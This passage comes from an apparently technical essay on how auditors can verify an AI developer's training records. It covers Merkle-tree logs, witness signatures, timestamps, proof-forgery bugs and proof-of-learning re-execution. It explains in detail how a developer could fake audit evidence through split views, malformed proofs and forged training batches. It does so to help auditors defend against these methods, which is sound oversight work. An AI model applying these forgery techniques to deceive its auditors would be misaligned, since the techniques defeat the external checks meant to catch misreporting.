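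Auditors of an AI developer have an easier task because there may be five of them rather than a billion, and they can email each other a 32-byte root every day. The more likely obstacle is a confidentiality agreement. One that covers everything the developer sends would also cover the roots, even though a root reveals almost nothing about the records. An auditor should therefore insist on the right to publish roots and to know who else receives them.

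If the developer publishes its roots in one place, auditors don't need to compare them in pairs. Crosby and Wallach suggest this as an alternative to gossip. A blockchain could serve as that place, because everyone who follows it sees the same sequence of entries. Brorsson and colleagues consider blockchains too demanding for messaging apps, since each user would have to run the software that checks the whole chain, but a handful of auditors could run it.

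A public ledger doesn't prevent a split view by itself. The developer could write both series of roots to the same blockchain from two different accounts and give each auditor one account to check. Every auditor would then find the expected root on a ledger that nobody can alter. To prevent this, the auditors must agree beforehand on a single account or address and treat any second root for the same log size as a violation.

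### How many witnesses have to sign?

Witnesses check each new root before the auditor accepts it. The developer sends them the root with a consistency proof from the last root they signed. An honest witness countersigns only if the proof is valid, and never signs two different roots for the same log size. The auditor accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

Suppose there are n witnesses, and d of them are dishonest and will sign anything. For a split view, the developer needs enough signatures on each of two conflicting roots. The d dishonest witnesses sign both. Each of the n − d honest witnesses signs only the one it receives, so the developer does best to send one root to half of them and the other root to the rest. Each root then collects

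```
d + (n − d)/2  =  (n + d)/2   signatures
```

If d of the n witnesses are dishonest, the auditor must require signatures from more than (n + d)/2 witnesses. With ten witnesses, two of them dishonest, four honest witnesses can sign one root and the other four a different root. The two dishonest witnesses can sign both, giving each root six signatures, so a threshold of six fails even though it is a majority. A threshold of seven is enough because any two groups of seven among ten witnesses share at least four members, so at least two honest witnesses would have to sign both roots.

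A higher threshold also makes it easier to block an honest developer. If the two dishonest witnesses refuse to sign, only eight signatures are available, so the threshold can be seven or eight but not nine. In general, if d of n witnesses are dishonest, a threshold can be both safe and reachable only when d is less than a third of n, because n − d must be greater than (n + d)/2. Parakeet, a design for directories of encryption keys that Brorsson and colleagues discuss, therefore requires signatures from two thirds of a fixed group. Its simulations use up to 50 witnesses.

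If the developer picks every witness, d may be as large as n. The formula then requires more than n signatures, which is impossible. A milder form of the same problem arises if the developer pays the witnesses or can replace those that object, because the auditor can no longer estimate d reliably. A tamper-resistant counter in the developer's hardware could replace part of what a witness does, but the auditor would then have to trust the hardware.

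Brorsson and colleagues doubt that even 50 independent witnesses are enough for a large messaging service, since a state could corrupt most of a small, well-known group. They propose a random committee drawn afresh from all users. Each user's phone combines a public random value with a secret key to learn whether it was chosen, and nobody else finds out until it signs, so an attacker doesn't know in advance whom to bribe. With a billion users, a fifth of them offline, and 128-bit security, a phone would have to receive 1,541 signatures if 1% of users are malicious and 20,537 if 20% are. A training log has no such population to draw on, so the realistic choice is a small group of named witnesses with different interests, such as regulators, universities and rival developers.

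The auditor's software must also count witnesses correctly. Sigstore is a widely used system for signing software and recording the signatures in public logs. Users of its Go library, sigstore-go, can require evidence from several separate logs before accepting a signature. According to *CVE-2026-49834* (2026), an entry in OSV's database of open-source vulnerabilities, versions before 1.2.0 counted log entries or validation paths instead of distinct logs, so a single compromised log could satisfy a policy that required two or three. OSV rates the flaw as medium severity, at 5.9 out of 10. If an auditor's software made the same mistake, one witness could meet a threshold of seven by signing seven times.

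### Dating a record from both sides

Consistency proofs establish the order of the roots, but any date in a signed root comes from the developer's own clock. To date a record, an auditor needs to establish both the earliest and the latest time it could have been written.

A trusted timestamp shows that a record was made no later than a certain time. The developer sends the root to an independent timestamping service, which signs it together with the current time. Everything under the root must have existed by then, because finding records later that match the root would require breaking the hash function. Writing the root to a blockchain has the same effect, with the block's time as the limit. A developer who rewrites the log in June can't get a March timestamp for the new version unless the service cheats or loses control of its signing key.

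However, timestamps do not prevent split views. A developer could have ten different roots timestamped on the same day and choose months later which one to present.

The developer can show that a record was made no earlier than a certain time by including in it a public value that nobody could have predicted, such as a long random number that an independent service publishes every minute. If R5 contains the number published at noon on 3 March, the developer can't have completed R5 before noon unless it guessed the number. To start their system, Brorsson and colleagues suggest using a hash of current stock market data as the first random value, because an attacker who knew the value in advance could prepare keys that win places on the committee. Later values build on earlier ones through a chain of hashes, so a user who knows that one value was unpredictable at the time can conclude that every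 value built on it is more recent.

If the root over R5 also has a timestamp from six o'clock that evening, the developer wrote R5 between noon and six:

```
12:00   the service publishes the random number V
        the developer writes R5, including V, and computes the root
18:00   the timestamping service signs the root
```

The timestamp shows that every record under the root existed by that time, but V shows only that R5 and the hashes above it were created after V was generated. R4 might be months older unless it contains its own fresh number.

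Both limits apply only to when the record was written. The developer could have run the test in January and copied the result into R5 on 3 March, or made the result up that afternoon. But the developer can no longer invent the whole log on the morning of the audit. If every record contains a fresh public random number and every root gets a timestamp within hours, a false account of a three-month training run takes three months to write, and the developer has to commit to each part before it knows how the run will turn out. Without the timestamps, the developer could insert old random numbers afterwards, since they remain public, and without the random numbers, it could write the records in advance.

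### Split views in certificate logs

Brorsson and colleagues cite three cases in which Certificate Transparency logs showed inconsistent views, and the public reports attribute all three to operating errors. Sleevi (2016) announced for the Chrome browser, in *Upcoming CT Log Removal*, that the log run by the Spanish certificate authority Izenpe had shown two conflicting trees. The operator had used the same signing key for its real log and a test version.

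The second case, at the security company Venafi, was a rollback followed by a fork. According to the company's own account, its log had 90,167 entries on the evening of 28 February 2017, when an outage at its cloud provider had already stopped the backups. An automatic process shut down the machine and later replaced it, and the new machine restored the last successful backup. It then signed a root over 90,161 entries that didn't match the earlier history. Nine monitors received this root in about two minutes, before Venafi stopped the machine and restored the correct version. Ayer (2017), in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*, reported that the log could not provide a valid consistency proof between the faulty root and a later one. (STH stands for signed tree head, the name that these logs use for a signed root.)

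The discussion that followed shows how hard it is to excuse even an honest mistake. Ben Laurie, one of the designers of Certificate Transparency, argued against removing the log if Venafi could show that it now contained every certificate behind the faulty root. Ryan Sleevi of Chrome replied that, between two roots, Venafi might have promised to include a certificate and then dropped it, and nobody would know until that certificate turned up. Ayer added that a log operator can't withdraw a signed root, so every monitor that found this one would raise the alarm again. Chrome removed the log. Sleevi (2017), in *Upcoming Log Removal*, blamed the cloud outage and estimated that the removal affected fewer than 2,000 certificates.

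In the third case, TrustAsia had copied its production systems for a stress test, and a test machine connected to the real log by mistake. *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs* (Ayer, 2020) reported a faulty root over 228,935 entries, a size the log had passed two weeks earlier. Another observer, Kurt Roeckx, found in his own collection of roots that the log had signed the faulty root within a second of a correct one over 454,600 entries. Chrome retired two of TrustAsia's logs, as announced in *Retiring TrustAsia Log2020 and Log2021* (O'Brien, 2020).

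In his talk *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 16 fatal and 7 nonfatal log failures between 2016 and 2025. Four of the fatal failures were inconsistent roots. He notes in his summary on transparency.dev that checks intended for malicious logs have in practice caught innocent mistakes.

These cases are good evidence that independent monitors who keep old roots can detect a fork within hours. They are weaker evidence about deliberate attacks, because a dishonest operator would show the false branch only to its target. Venafi sent its faulty root to nine monitors, and anyone collecting roots could get TrustAsia's. No malicious case is known, which could mean that nobody has tried this or that an attempt went unnoticed.

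An auditor of AI training would also find it harder to act on an inconsistent log. Chrome can drop a faulty log because websites can have their certificates logged elsewhere, but there is no second log of the same training run. A developer caught with two conflicting roots could blame a restored backup, as Venafi truthfully did, and an outsider would have trouble disproving it. The developer and auditor should agree before training starts on what the auditor will conclude from an inconsistent root, whatever its cause.

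### Key directories in messaging apps

Messaging services face the same problem with their directories of encryption keys, because an operator that shows one user a false key can read that user's messages. Brorsson and colleagues reviewed the main deployments in early 2024 and found none of their protections against split views satisfactory. WhatsApp published its commitments in an Amazon storage area with a five-year retention period, which made consistency depend on one outside company. Zoom said it would work with independent auditors but did not yet have them. Apple's iMessage had users' devices compare commitments through the messages themselves. Since Apple runs both the key directory and the message service, it could in principle give a victim false keys and then alter the comparison data.

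Fasllija, Heimberger and Paul (2026) report in *Signal and Ready to MINGLE* that by May 2026, deployments had come to rely on a few third-party auditors. They warn that outsiders could pressure or compromise these auditors, or that the auditors might not check continuously. Their proposal, MINGLE, returns to gossip inside encrypted messages and adds 119 bytes to each message that carries it. In a simulation with 12,000 users, 20% took part and attached the data to about 5% of their messages. MINGLE produced evidence of a targeted split view in about five minutes. To avoid detection, an operator would have to block every message between the victim and the rest of the network.

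MINGLE can't immediately detect a split view that begins when a user first registers, because that user has no earlier commitment to compare. It can detect the split only once a message passes between the two sides. An auditor hired after a training run has finished also has no earlier commitment to compare, and lacks the stream of everyday messages that might expose a split. That auditor has to find someone who received a root while the run was still going on.

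## Can a proof be forged without breaking the hash function?

Every guarantee so far has rested on collision resistance, which applies to single strings. An auditor needs a similar guarantee for whole logs, that nobody can find two different logs with the same root. Collision resistance provides this only if the auditor's program always turns different logs into different strings. A badly written program can compute the same root from two different logs, or accept a record that was never included in the root calculation, even when the hash function works perfectly.

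Most known cases come from blockchains, where programs may pay out money as soon as a proof passes, so attackers have a strong reason to look for such flaws. Training logs would use the same kinds of trees and proofs.

### Records that pass as pairs of hashes

Bitcoin groups payments into blocks and fixes the contents of each block with a Merkle root. Its Merkle tree hashes records and pairs of hashes in the same way, with no leading byte to tell them apart. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so the input for a pair is always 64 bytes. If a record is also 64 bytes long, a program can't distinguish it from a pair.

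Suppose a developer builds a log of four records by this rule. R3 is 64 bytes long, and its first half, x, is the hash of a fifth record, F, which the developer keeps back:

```
            root
          /      \
       h01        h23
      /   \      /   \
    h0    h1   h2    h3
    |     |    |     |
    R0    R1   R2    R3 = x || y
                          |
                          F    (x is the hash of F)
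```

An auditor who downloads the log finds R0 to R3. A second auditor asks about F and receives it with the hashes y, h2 and h01. Hashing F gives x, and hashing x and y together gives h3. Combining h3 with h2, and the result with h01, gives the root. F passes the check although it isn't in the log, and the developer didn't need to find a hash collision.

A training log could easily contain a suitable record, because the hashes of the weights before and after a stretch of training together take up exactly 64 bytes. The first auditor would see two strings that look like hashes, and would have to ask for the weights that supposedly hash to x to learn that there are none.

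Bitcoin Optech's *Merkle tree vulnerabilities* dates the discovery of this attack (CVE-2017-12842) to 2017. It threatens lightweight programs that check only the payments relevant to them. Forging a payment is feasible but expensive, because the 64 bytes must also form a valid payment. A record made of two hashes doesn't have to meet that requirement, so the same attack would cost an AI developer almost nothing.

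The leading bytes in the IETF's RFC 9162 prevent this. They make h3 equal to H(0x00 || x || y), while reading R3 as a pair would require H(0x01 || x || y), and the two can match only if somebody finds a collision. The specification calls this domain separation and says it is required for second-preimage resistance, which means that nobody can find a different log with the same root as an existing one. Bitcoin can't easily change its hashing rule, so its developers have proposed banning 64-byte payments instead, and were still discussing that proposal, BIP54, in 2026.

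### Two lists with one root

Bitcoin's tree has another weakness when the number of hashes on a level is odd. To complete the last pair, the program joins the last hash to itself. Voight (2012), in *Full Disclosure*, announced that different lists can therefore have the same root. With three records, the program repeats h2. With four records, the last of which is a second copy of R2, it gets h2 twice anyway:

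```
R0, R1, R2        root = H( H(h0 || h1) || H(h2 || h2) )
R0, R1, R2, R2    root = H( H(h0 || h1) || H(h2 || h2) )
```

Domain separation would not help here, because both lists contain only genuine records and the program hashes the same strings for each.

In Bitcoin, the longer list is invalid because it spends the same money twice. An attacker could send it to a computer on the network before the valid list arrived. The computer would record the root as belonging to an invalid block and then reject the valid one. According to Bitcoin Optech, developers fixed the flaw, CVE-2012-2459, before anyone is known to have exploited it. They accidentally reintroduced a variation in 2016 and found another in 2023. Work in 2026 included a formal verification (a mathematical proof) that the program's check for duplicates works as intended.

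By the same rule, a training log of twelve records has the same root as the sixteen-record log made by repeating its last four records. A developer could tell one auditor that it had trained on the batches in those four records once, and tell another that it had trained on them twice.

RFC 9162 never duplicates a hash to fill in for a missing partner. An unpaired hash moves up the tree unchanged until it can be paired, so the root of three records is H(0x01 || h01 || h2), where h01 is the combined hash of the first two records and h2 is the hash of the third, R2. Adding a second R2 changes the right-hand part from h2 to H(0x01 || h2 || h2), which changes the root.

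### How many records does the root cover?

A root is always 32 bytes long, so its length doesn't reveal how many records the log holds. The auditor needs that number to work out the shape of the tree, which determines how many hashes a proof should contain and on which side each belongs.

Suppose a developer ran a safety test five times and logged the results as R0 to R4. R4 is the best result. The tree follows RFC 9162, so h4 has no partner until the top:

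```
root = H(0x01 || h0123 || h4)
```

The inclusion proof for R4 is the single hash h0123. In a log of two records, the proof for the second record is also a single hash on the left. The developer can therefore tell an auditor that it ran the test only twice and that R4 is the second result, and the proof will pass.

If the auditor asks for the first result, the developer cannot produce it. The developer would need a record whose hash is h0123, but that hash came from an input beginning with 1, and records begin with 0. The auditor needs the record itself for this check, because in a list of hashes the developer could present h0123 as the hash of a first record.

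The developer should therefore sign the root and the number of records together. It can still sign a false number, but it can't give two auditors different numbers for the same root without leaving signed evidence. An auditor can confirm the number by downloading every record and rebuilding the tree.

The program must also use the number correctly. RFC 9162's procedure first compares the record's position with the size of the log and rejects the proof if the position is too high. Hyperbridge, a service that carries messages between blockchains, omitted this comparison. According to Range, an impossible position made Hyperbridge's program leave the message out of the root calculation, so the proof no longer depended on the message.

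An attacker used the flaw on 13 April 2026 to take control of a digital token and create about a billion units. The faulty code was more than two years old. Verichains' *How a Missing Bounds Check Led to $237K Exploit on Hyperbridge* gives the first estimate of the loss, and Blockport's *Hyperbridge revises April hack loss to about $2.5M* gives a later one. The later estimate includes a separate withdrawal about an hour before the units were created, so the forged proof probably accounts for only part of it.

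### One string with two meanings

Before hashing a record, a program has to turn it into a string of bytes. Two records that produce the same string have the same hash. Suppose a format writes the evaluation number and then the number of refusals, with nothing in between. Evaluation 5 with 940 refusals becomes "5940", and so does evaluation 59 with 40 refusals. The developer can commit to that string and later present it as either record.

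Separators or fixed field lengths solve this simple case, but common file formats cause subtler problems. JSON, a text format for structured data, allows programs to write the same fields in a different order or with different spacing, so an honest record can fail the hash check after another program saves it again. Some programs also accept a JSON record that contains the same field twice. If a record lists "refusals" as 700 and again as 940, one program may display the first value and another the second, and the hash check passes in both cases.

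A general log design may not specify how entries are encoded. *Verifiable Data Structures* (Eijdenberg, Laurie and Cutter, 2015) describes log-backed maps, which are lookup tables built from a log, but leaves the format of log entries open. Its example program writes them as JSON. RFC 9162 is stricter for entries that announce a certificate before its issue. It requires them to use DER, an encoding that allows only one string for each value.

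An AI developer would need an equally strict rule for numbers, text and weights. The rule should also specify any rounding. Xu and colleagues' ledger rounds weights to eight decimal places, so two models that differ only in later decimals produce the same string. Differences that small are probably harmless in most models, but an auditor should know that the commitment doesn't cover them.

### Mistakes in checking complex proofs

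An auditor who wants several records at once needs less data with a combined proof. In the first section's log of eight records, separate proofs for R4 and R5 contain six hashes in total. A combined proof needs only h67 and h0123, because the auditor can compute h4 and h5 from the records. But the program that checks a combined proof must track several branches, which makes mistakes more likely.

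OpenZeppelin publishes widely used code for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. MITRE's *OpenZeppelin Contracts's MerkleProof multiproofs may allow proving arbitrary leaves for specific trees* (2023) describes a flaw, CVE-2023-34459, in how versions 4.7.0 to 4.9.1 of this code checked combined proofs. If one of the two values directly below the root was zero, an attacker could construct a valid proof for any records. The zero could appear by accident in a very small tree of unhashed records, or a "malicious tree builder" could insert it deliberately.

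MITRE's entry rates the flaw as medium severity, at 5.3 out of 10, partly because an attack needs a specially prepared tree. An AI developer that runs its own log builds the tree itself, so it can prepare one. Version 4.9.2 fixed the flaw, and single-record proofs were never affected. MITRE recommends that users of older versions rebuild at least the first level of the tree before accepting a root from someone else.

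A similar mistake enabled one of the largest cryptocurrency thefts. In October 2022, an attacker withdrew 2 million BNB, the currency of BNB Chain, through a bridge between two of its blockchains. A bridge pays out money on one blockchain after receiving proof of a matching transaction on the other. BNB Chain (2022) attributed the theft to a forged proof that exploited a common software library. PT SWARM's *Binance Smart Chain Token Bridge Hack* values the stolen currency at $586 million, or $293 per BNB. The attacker moved much less out of BNB Chain's own network before its operators stopped the blockchain. Verichains' *Binance Chain Bridge Exploitation Writeup* puts that amount at roughly $90 million, and Zellic puts it at about $100 million.

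Verichains traces the cause to how the library checked a proof for several neighbouring records. For each step up the tree, the proof had one slot for a left hash and one for a right hash. One slot should always be empty, because the hash that the program has just computed belongs there. If both were filled, the program used only the left hash to compute the next one, so anyone could change the right hash without changing the root. But another part of the program relied on the right hash to check further records, so the attacker could get a record accepted that the root didn't cover.

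Omik's *Hack Analysis* reports that Binance, the company behind the bridge, fixed the program by making it reject any proof with both places filled. Verichains' *From Nil to Spoof* describes another critical flaw in the same family of proof checkers. BNB Chain patched that flaw on the day it received the report, before any theft.

Proofs that a record is absent have failed too. ChainSecurity's *When Empty Means Valid* (2025) examines a library that returned an empty result both when a record was absent and when a proof stopped partway through the tree, so an incomplete proof of presence counted as a complete proof of absence. A developer at Curve Finance, a cryptocurrency exchange, discovered the flaw in March 2025, and all known affected services have since patched it. The fix adds a final instruction to reject any proof that the program has not positively identified as valid. An auditor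 would need that instruction in any program that checks whether a log lacks a particular book.

People soon noticed the missing money in the BNB and Hyperbridge cases. A forged proof in an audit would leave no such trace, so the auditor has to find the flaw before relying on the program.

### What the auditor should control

The risk of forgery is greater if the developer also supplies the program that checks the proofs. The developer could choose an old library with a known flaw, or write a program that always prints "valid". If the developer defines the record format, it can make the format ambiguous so that the same record can be interpreted in two ways. If it also supplies the test cases and includes only valid proofs, a program that accepts everything will pass.

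An auditor should therefore settle several things independently, preferably before training starts:

- The specification should name the hash function, the leading bytes, the shape of the tree and every condition for rejecting a proof. RFC 9162 sets these out step by step.
- The encoding should give each record exactly one string, and the auditor's program should reject any other form, including duplicate fields.
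- The number of records should be under the same signature as the root. The auditor should rebuild whole trees from the records from time to time.
- The auditor should write the checking program from the specification, or choose a maintained library and confirm its version. Zellic's *Vulnerable MerkleProof library version* found a project that still included the flawed OpenZeppelin code, although it didn't use the affected functions. Running a second program by different programmers can reveal mistakes in the first.
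- The tests should include many invalid proofs. Starting from a valid proof for R5, the auditor can change a digit in the record, remove a hash, add one, swap two, or give a position beyond the end of the log. The program should reject every version. It should also reject a pair of hashes presented as a record.

The same care applies to code that counts witness signatures, as the flaw in sigstore-go showed.

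Engineers can fix these flaws, often with a few lines of code, but the fixes don't prevent invented records. A developer that recorded 940 refusals instead of 700 can still supply a valid proof.

A valid proof can support a fraudulent payment, as a theft from the Verus-Ethereum bridge in May 2026 showed. According to CryptoPotato's *Hacker Steals Over $11M From Verus-Ethereum Bridge*, the bridge correctly checked the Merkle proof, the hash of the payment instructions, and the signatures of eight out of fifteen notaries on the root, but it did not check whether the amounts in the original transaction matched the payment. The attacker spent about $10 and received $11.58 million. The notaries, whose role resembles that of witnesses, had signed a root over a record that broke none of the rules they applied.

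The security company Blockaid estimated that about ten lines of code would fix the bridge, because the program already had both amounts and only needed to compare them. An auditor who sees a count of 940 refusals in R5 has no second figure to compare it with.

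## Can an auditor catch a false training record by re-running parts of it?

An auditor may have nothing to compare R5 with, but can check a training step by repeating it. If the developer says that training on a certain batch turned one checkpoint into the next, the auditor can load the first checkpoint, train on that batch and check whether the result matches the second. This method, called re-execution, tests whether the computation was done correctly, which a hash tree can't show.

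### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned re-execution into a protocol. During training, the developer keeps a transcript with the checkpoints saved at regular intervals, the list of examples in each batch, a cryptographic signature of those examples, and the settings, such as the learning rate and the model's architecture. In the simplest form of training, each step follows this rule:

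```
W(t+1) = W(t) − η · g(W(t), B(t))
```

W(t) stands for the weights before step t, B(t) for the batch, and η for the learning rate. The gradient g tells the software how a small change in each weight would affect the model's average error on the batch. The transcript contains everything on the right-hand side, so the auditor can compute the left-hand side:

1. Test whether the starting weights look like a random draw from the declared distribution. If training started from an existing model, ask for that model's transcript too.
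2. Choose a checkpoint W(t) and repeat the next k steps with the listed batches, which gives W'(t+k).
3. Measure the distance between W'(t+k) and the developer's own checkpoint W(t+k). Accept the segment if the distance is below a threshold δ.

The auditor must check the starting weights, because if the developer had already trained them on a forbidden book, the auditor could re-run every later step and find nothing wrong. A stricter auditor could require the developer to generate the starting weights from a public random number released just before the run. The auditor could then recompute them exactly, and the developer couldn't have trained them in advance.

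The third step needs a threshold because two honest runs of the same computation rarely agree to the last digit. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds back to 100, and so does adding another 0.4. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of GPU split it differently. Even on a single machine, the software may run a quick speed test and pick a different order each time.

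The threshold has to be larger than this noise but much smaller than the distance between two runs that use the same data with different random choices. A dishonest developer's changes will pass if they keep the difference below the threshold.

### Designed to stop thieves

Jia and colleagues wanted to settle disputes over who trained a model. They assume an attacker who has stolen the finished weights and perhaps the training data, but doesn't know the random choices made during the original run. They count a false transcript as a successful attack only if producing it takes less computation than honest training. They also wanted to help a model's owner check the work of others paid to do part of the training.

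A developer that wants to hide a book from an auditor is in a much stronger position than this thief, because it has the true run, with every checkpoint, seed and batch, and can spend as much computing power as it likes on a false transcript. A forgery that cost twice as much as the original training would fall outside Jia and colleagues' definition of an attack, but a developer facing a lawsuit might consider that a small expense.

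Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) limit their attacker in the same way in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*. They argue that anyone willing to spend more than the honest trainer would do better to train a model honestly. That makes sense for a thief who wants a model, but not for a developer who already has one and wants to conceal how it was made. If a thief has the resources to produce a forgery, the developer does too, but evidence that thieves lack those resources is little reason to think developers do.

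### Breaks in the original scheme

Jia and colleagues supported their claim with experiments rather than a proof of security. In the same year, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, reported false transcripts that passed verification and took significantly less computation than honest training. Jia and colleagues had assumed that somebody with only the final weights and the training data couldn't find intermediate checkpoints and matching data with little computation. Their rules also allowed the attacker to modify the dataset, and the attack depended on this.

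Fang, Jia and colleagues, who included several of the scheme's inventors, re-examined both papers in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). They found that Zhang and colleagues' attack needed lenient settings, such as a checkpoint only every 100 steps and a threshold of 0.1. On one standard image dataset, the attack failed when they reduced both the checkpoint interval and the threshold by a factor of ten. The auditor should choose these settings, so that attack is easy to prevent. But Fang and colleagues then developed their own attacks, which worked across different settings and took a fraction of the computation.

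Two assumptions had failed. Jia and colleagues had used one fixed threshold for the whole run, although the noise varies from step to step. To save effort, they had also proposed checking only the largest weight updates in each pass through the data, because they expected falsified transcripts to contain unusually large ones. Fang and colleagues showed that an attacker can influence which updates are largest, and so steer the auditor towards steps that will pass.

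The best possible rule would use the smallest threshold at each step that still accepts a required share of honest repeats, say 99%. Such a threshold provably exists, but nobody can yet calculate it. Doing so requires the exact distribution of the noise at that step, which depends on the hardware and software, and there is no precise model of how this noise behaves during training. The auditor therefore has to choose a looser threshold and can't prove how much room it leaves for forgery.

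As a partial remedy, Fang and colleagues suggest a threshold that scales with the size of the update:

```
accept if  ‖g − g'‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g'‖)
```

Here g is the recorded update, g' is the auditor's repeat of it, and the double bars denote length. With α = 1, the two updates can differ in direction by at most 60 degrees, so the developer can no longer pass off a tiny step in an unrelated direction as noise. This rule stopped every attack known at the time, but there was no proof that it would stop future ones.

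Three years later, Chang and colleagues wrote that no one had yet fixed the weakness in schemes based on re-execution. They proposed trajectory matching, which tests the saved weights without using the training data.

### Replacing the data behind a true checkpoint

A developer that has done the real training can keep the true checkpoints and change only the batches listed between them, which is called data forging. If the true batch contained a page of a forbidden book, the developer looks for a permitted batch that would have changed the weights in almost the same way.

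Two different batches can produce the same update because a batch affects the weights only through an average over its examples. Suppose three examples push a weight by 0.3, −0.1 and 0.4, for an average of 0.2. Three other examples with pushes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have the same average, so an auditor can't tell from the update to that weight which batch the developer used. A match is easy to find for one weight, but for a whole model the averages must match for millions of weights at once.

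*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) reviews the dispute over how serious this threat is. Thudi and colleagues, who introduced the attack, proved that with large enough batches from the same source, a replacement can almost certainly come within any tolerance above zero. They also wrote a program that searches the permitted data for the best replacement it can find. A developer with a successful forgery could deny having trained on somebody's data or, without retraining, claim to have removed the data's influence from the model.

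Baluta and colleagues replied that the auditor should tolerate no error. They argued that a computer repeats a calculation exactly when given the original seeds, software and hardware, so any difference is evidence of cheating. They also proved that the existing forging methods cannot produce an exact match on the models and datasets in question.

Suliman and colleagues take a position between the two. They agree that zero error is achievable on the original hardware but consider it unrealistic to demand when the auditor uses different hardware. Whether forging works then depends on how the error from a forged batch compares with the error from an honest repeat, which the earlier papers on forging had not measured.

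### How large are honest errors and forged ones?

Suliman and colleagues trained four small models on tables, images and text, saved the checkpoints, and recomputed each checkpoint ten times. They recorded the largest distance between a saved checkpoint and its recomputation. They then used the published methods to forge batches for the same runs.

| Training mode | Largest honest error | Error with a fully forged batch |
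|---|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers | About 10⁻⁶ | At least 10,000 times the largest honest error |
| float16, a 16-bit format | About 7 × 10⁻⁵ | At least 10,000 times the largest honest error |
| bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format | About 6 × 10⁻⁴ | About 100 times the largest honest error |
| 32-bit, deterministic mode, same hardware | 0 | Not reported separately |

Deterministic mode, a software setting that fixes the order of the additions, supports Baluta and colleagues' claim only on the same hardware. When Suliman and colleagues trained in this mode on one type of GPU and recomputed on another, the error was about 10⁻⁶, higher than the 10⁻⁷ they measured between the same two GPUs in normal mode.

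For fully forged batches, the gap is wide enough that an auditor with a well-chosen threshold would reject all the forgeries in these tests. Forgeries are harder to detect when the developer replaces only one example, because in a batch of 100 that example contributes only a hundredth of the average. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, such forgeries produced errors that were about as large as honest ones, or ten times larger. With 32-bit numbers and batches of 2,000, the errors ranged from ten times to nearly 100,000 times the honest level.

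Most of this variation depends on how well the model already predicts the example. A well-predicted example has a tiny gradient, so any other well-predicted example can take its place. Early in training, most gradients are large and the search finds no good substitute. A developer that passes through its data ten times has to forge ten batches to remove one example, including the early ones, so an auditor should include the first pass in the checks. If the developer goes through the data only once, it needs to forge only one batch.

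Choosing the threshold is also difficult. If an auditor measures an honest error of 10⁻⁸ on an RTX 4090 GPU and sets the threshold there, an honest developer that trained on a Tesla V100 would fail, because errors between these GPUs are 10 to 100 times larger. Raising the threshold to allow for unknown hardware will also let some forgeries pass. The auditor should measure the honest error independently, because a developer that ran the calibration could add noise to get a looser threshold.

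The largest of the four models had 5.7 million weights, and the only one that processed text had about 660,000. Large language models have billions. Honest errors didn't grow with size among these four, which is mildly encouraging, but it isn't safe to assume the same for models a thousand times larger.

The test also gave the forger less freedom than a developer would have. Suliman and colleagues fixed the checkpoints in advance and let the attacker change only one batch. A developer that writes its own transcript could also change the intermediate checkpoints, as long as the last one matches the released model. They call it an open question whether someone could build a second transcript of this kind with ordinary updates throughout. Earlier attempts to do this by reordering the data were unlikely to succeed.

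### Could a forged batch match exactly?

Even an auditor with the original hardware would accept a different batch if it gave exactly the same gradient. Suliman and colleagues studied this possibility for fully connected networks, a simple type in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next.

For a batch of one, they proved that it can't happen: two different labelled examples never have the same gradient. Larger batches are different, because the developer can adjust many examples together. An infinite number of matching batches exists if

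```
d · b > d₁ · (d + b)
```

where d is the number of inputs per example, b is the batch size, and d₁ is the number of units in the first hidden layer. The left side counts the values that the forger can change. In one of their demonstrations, the batch contained 32 images of 784 pixels each and the network had eight hidden units. That gives 25,088 on the left and 6,528 on the right, so matching batches must exist, and they constructed one with an error of about 10⁻⁷.

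But the forged images weren't valid. A pixel in an image file has one of 256 values, whereas the matching batches contain arbitrary numbers, so an auditor who looks at them will reject them at once. No efficient method is known for finding a matching batch of valid images, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that none may exist. A proof of this conjecture would make exact re-execution strong evidence about the training data. For now, the conjecture is plausible but unproven and concerns simple networks, and there is no comparable analysis of the models that process text.

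### Getting the same bits on different hardware

A forger can hide less when the auditor has to tolerate less error. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removes the need for any tolerance, even if the trainer and auditor use different types of GPU. In its example, a company pays a service to train a model on the company's data and later suspects that something went wrong.

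The trainer calculates in 64-bit numbers and rounds each intermediate result, such as the output of one layer, to 32 bits. This removes most of the small differences between GPUs, but it can fail when a value falls close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down. For example, if results were rounded to whole numbers, the trainer might get 2.4999 and round to 2, while the auditor gets 2.5001 and rounds to 3. A single mismatch then spreads through the rest of the run.

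The trainer therefore keeps a log of rounding decisions. In this case it records "down", and the auditor, following the log, also rounds to 2. But copying every decision would cause new errors. If the trainer gets 3.0001 and rounds down to 3 while the auditor gets 2.9999, an auditor who also rounded down would end up at 2. So the trainer records a direction only when the value is near a rounding boundary. Otherwise it records "ignore", and the auditor rounds normally.

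With this method, Srivastava and colleagues obtained identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU. They trained ResNet-50 (an image model with 23 million weights) from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2 (a language model with 117 million). Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The compressed GPT-2 log took up about 20 MB per step, or about 43 GB for one pass through 1.1 million tokens (words or parts of words). The auditor needed only about 21 of the roughly 92 million decisions logged in each step, but the trainer can't predict which ones.

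Identical weights have identical hashes, so the trainer and auditor can compare whole runs through a Merkle tree of checkpoints. Suppose there are eight checkpoints, and the tree has the same layout as the log of R0 to R7. The auditor repeats the training, builds a second tree and finds a different root. The two then search for the first disagreement:

1. They compare h0123. It matches, so the first four checkpoints agree.
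2. They compare h45. It differs, so the first disagreement is at checkpoint 4 or 5.
3. They compare h4. It matches, so the disagreement arose between checkpoints 4 and 5.

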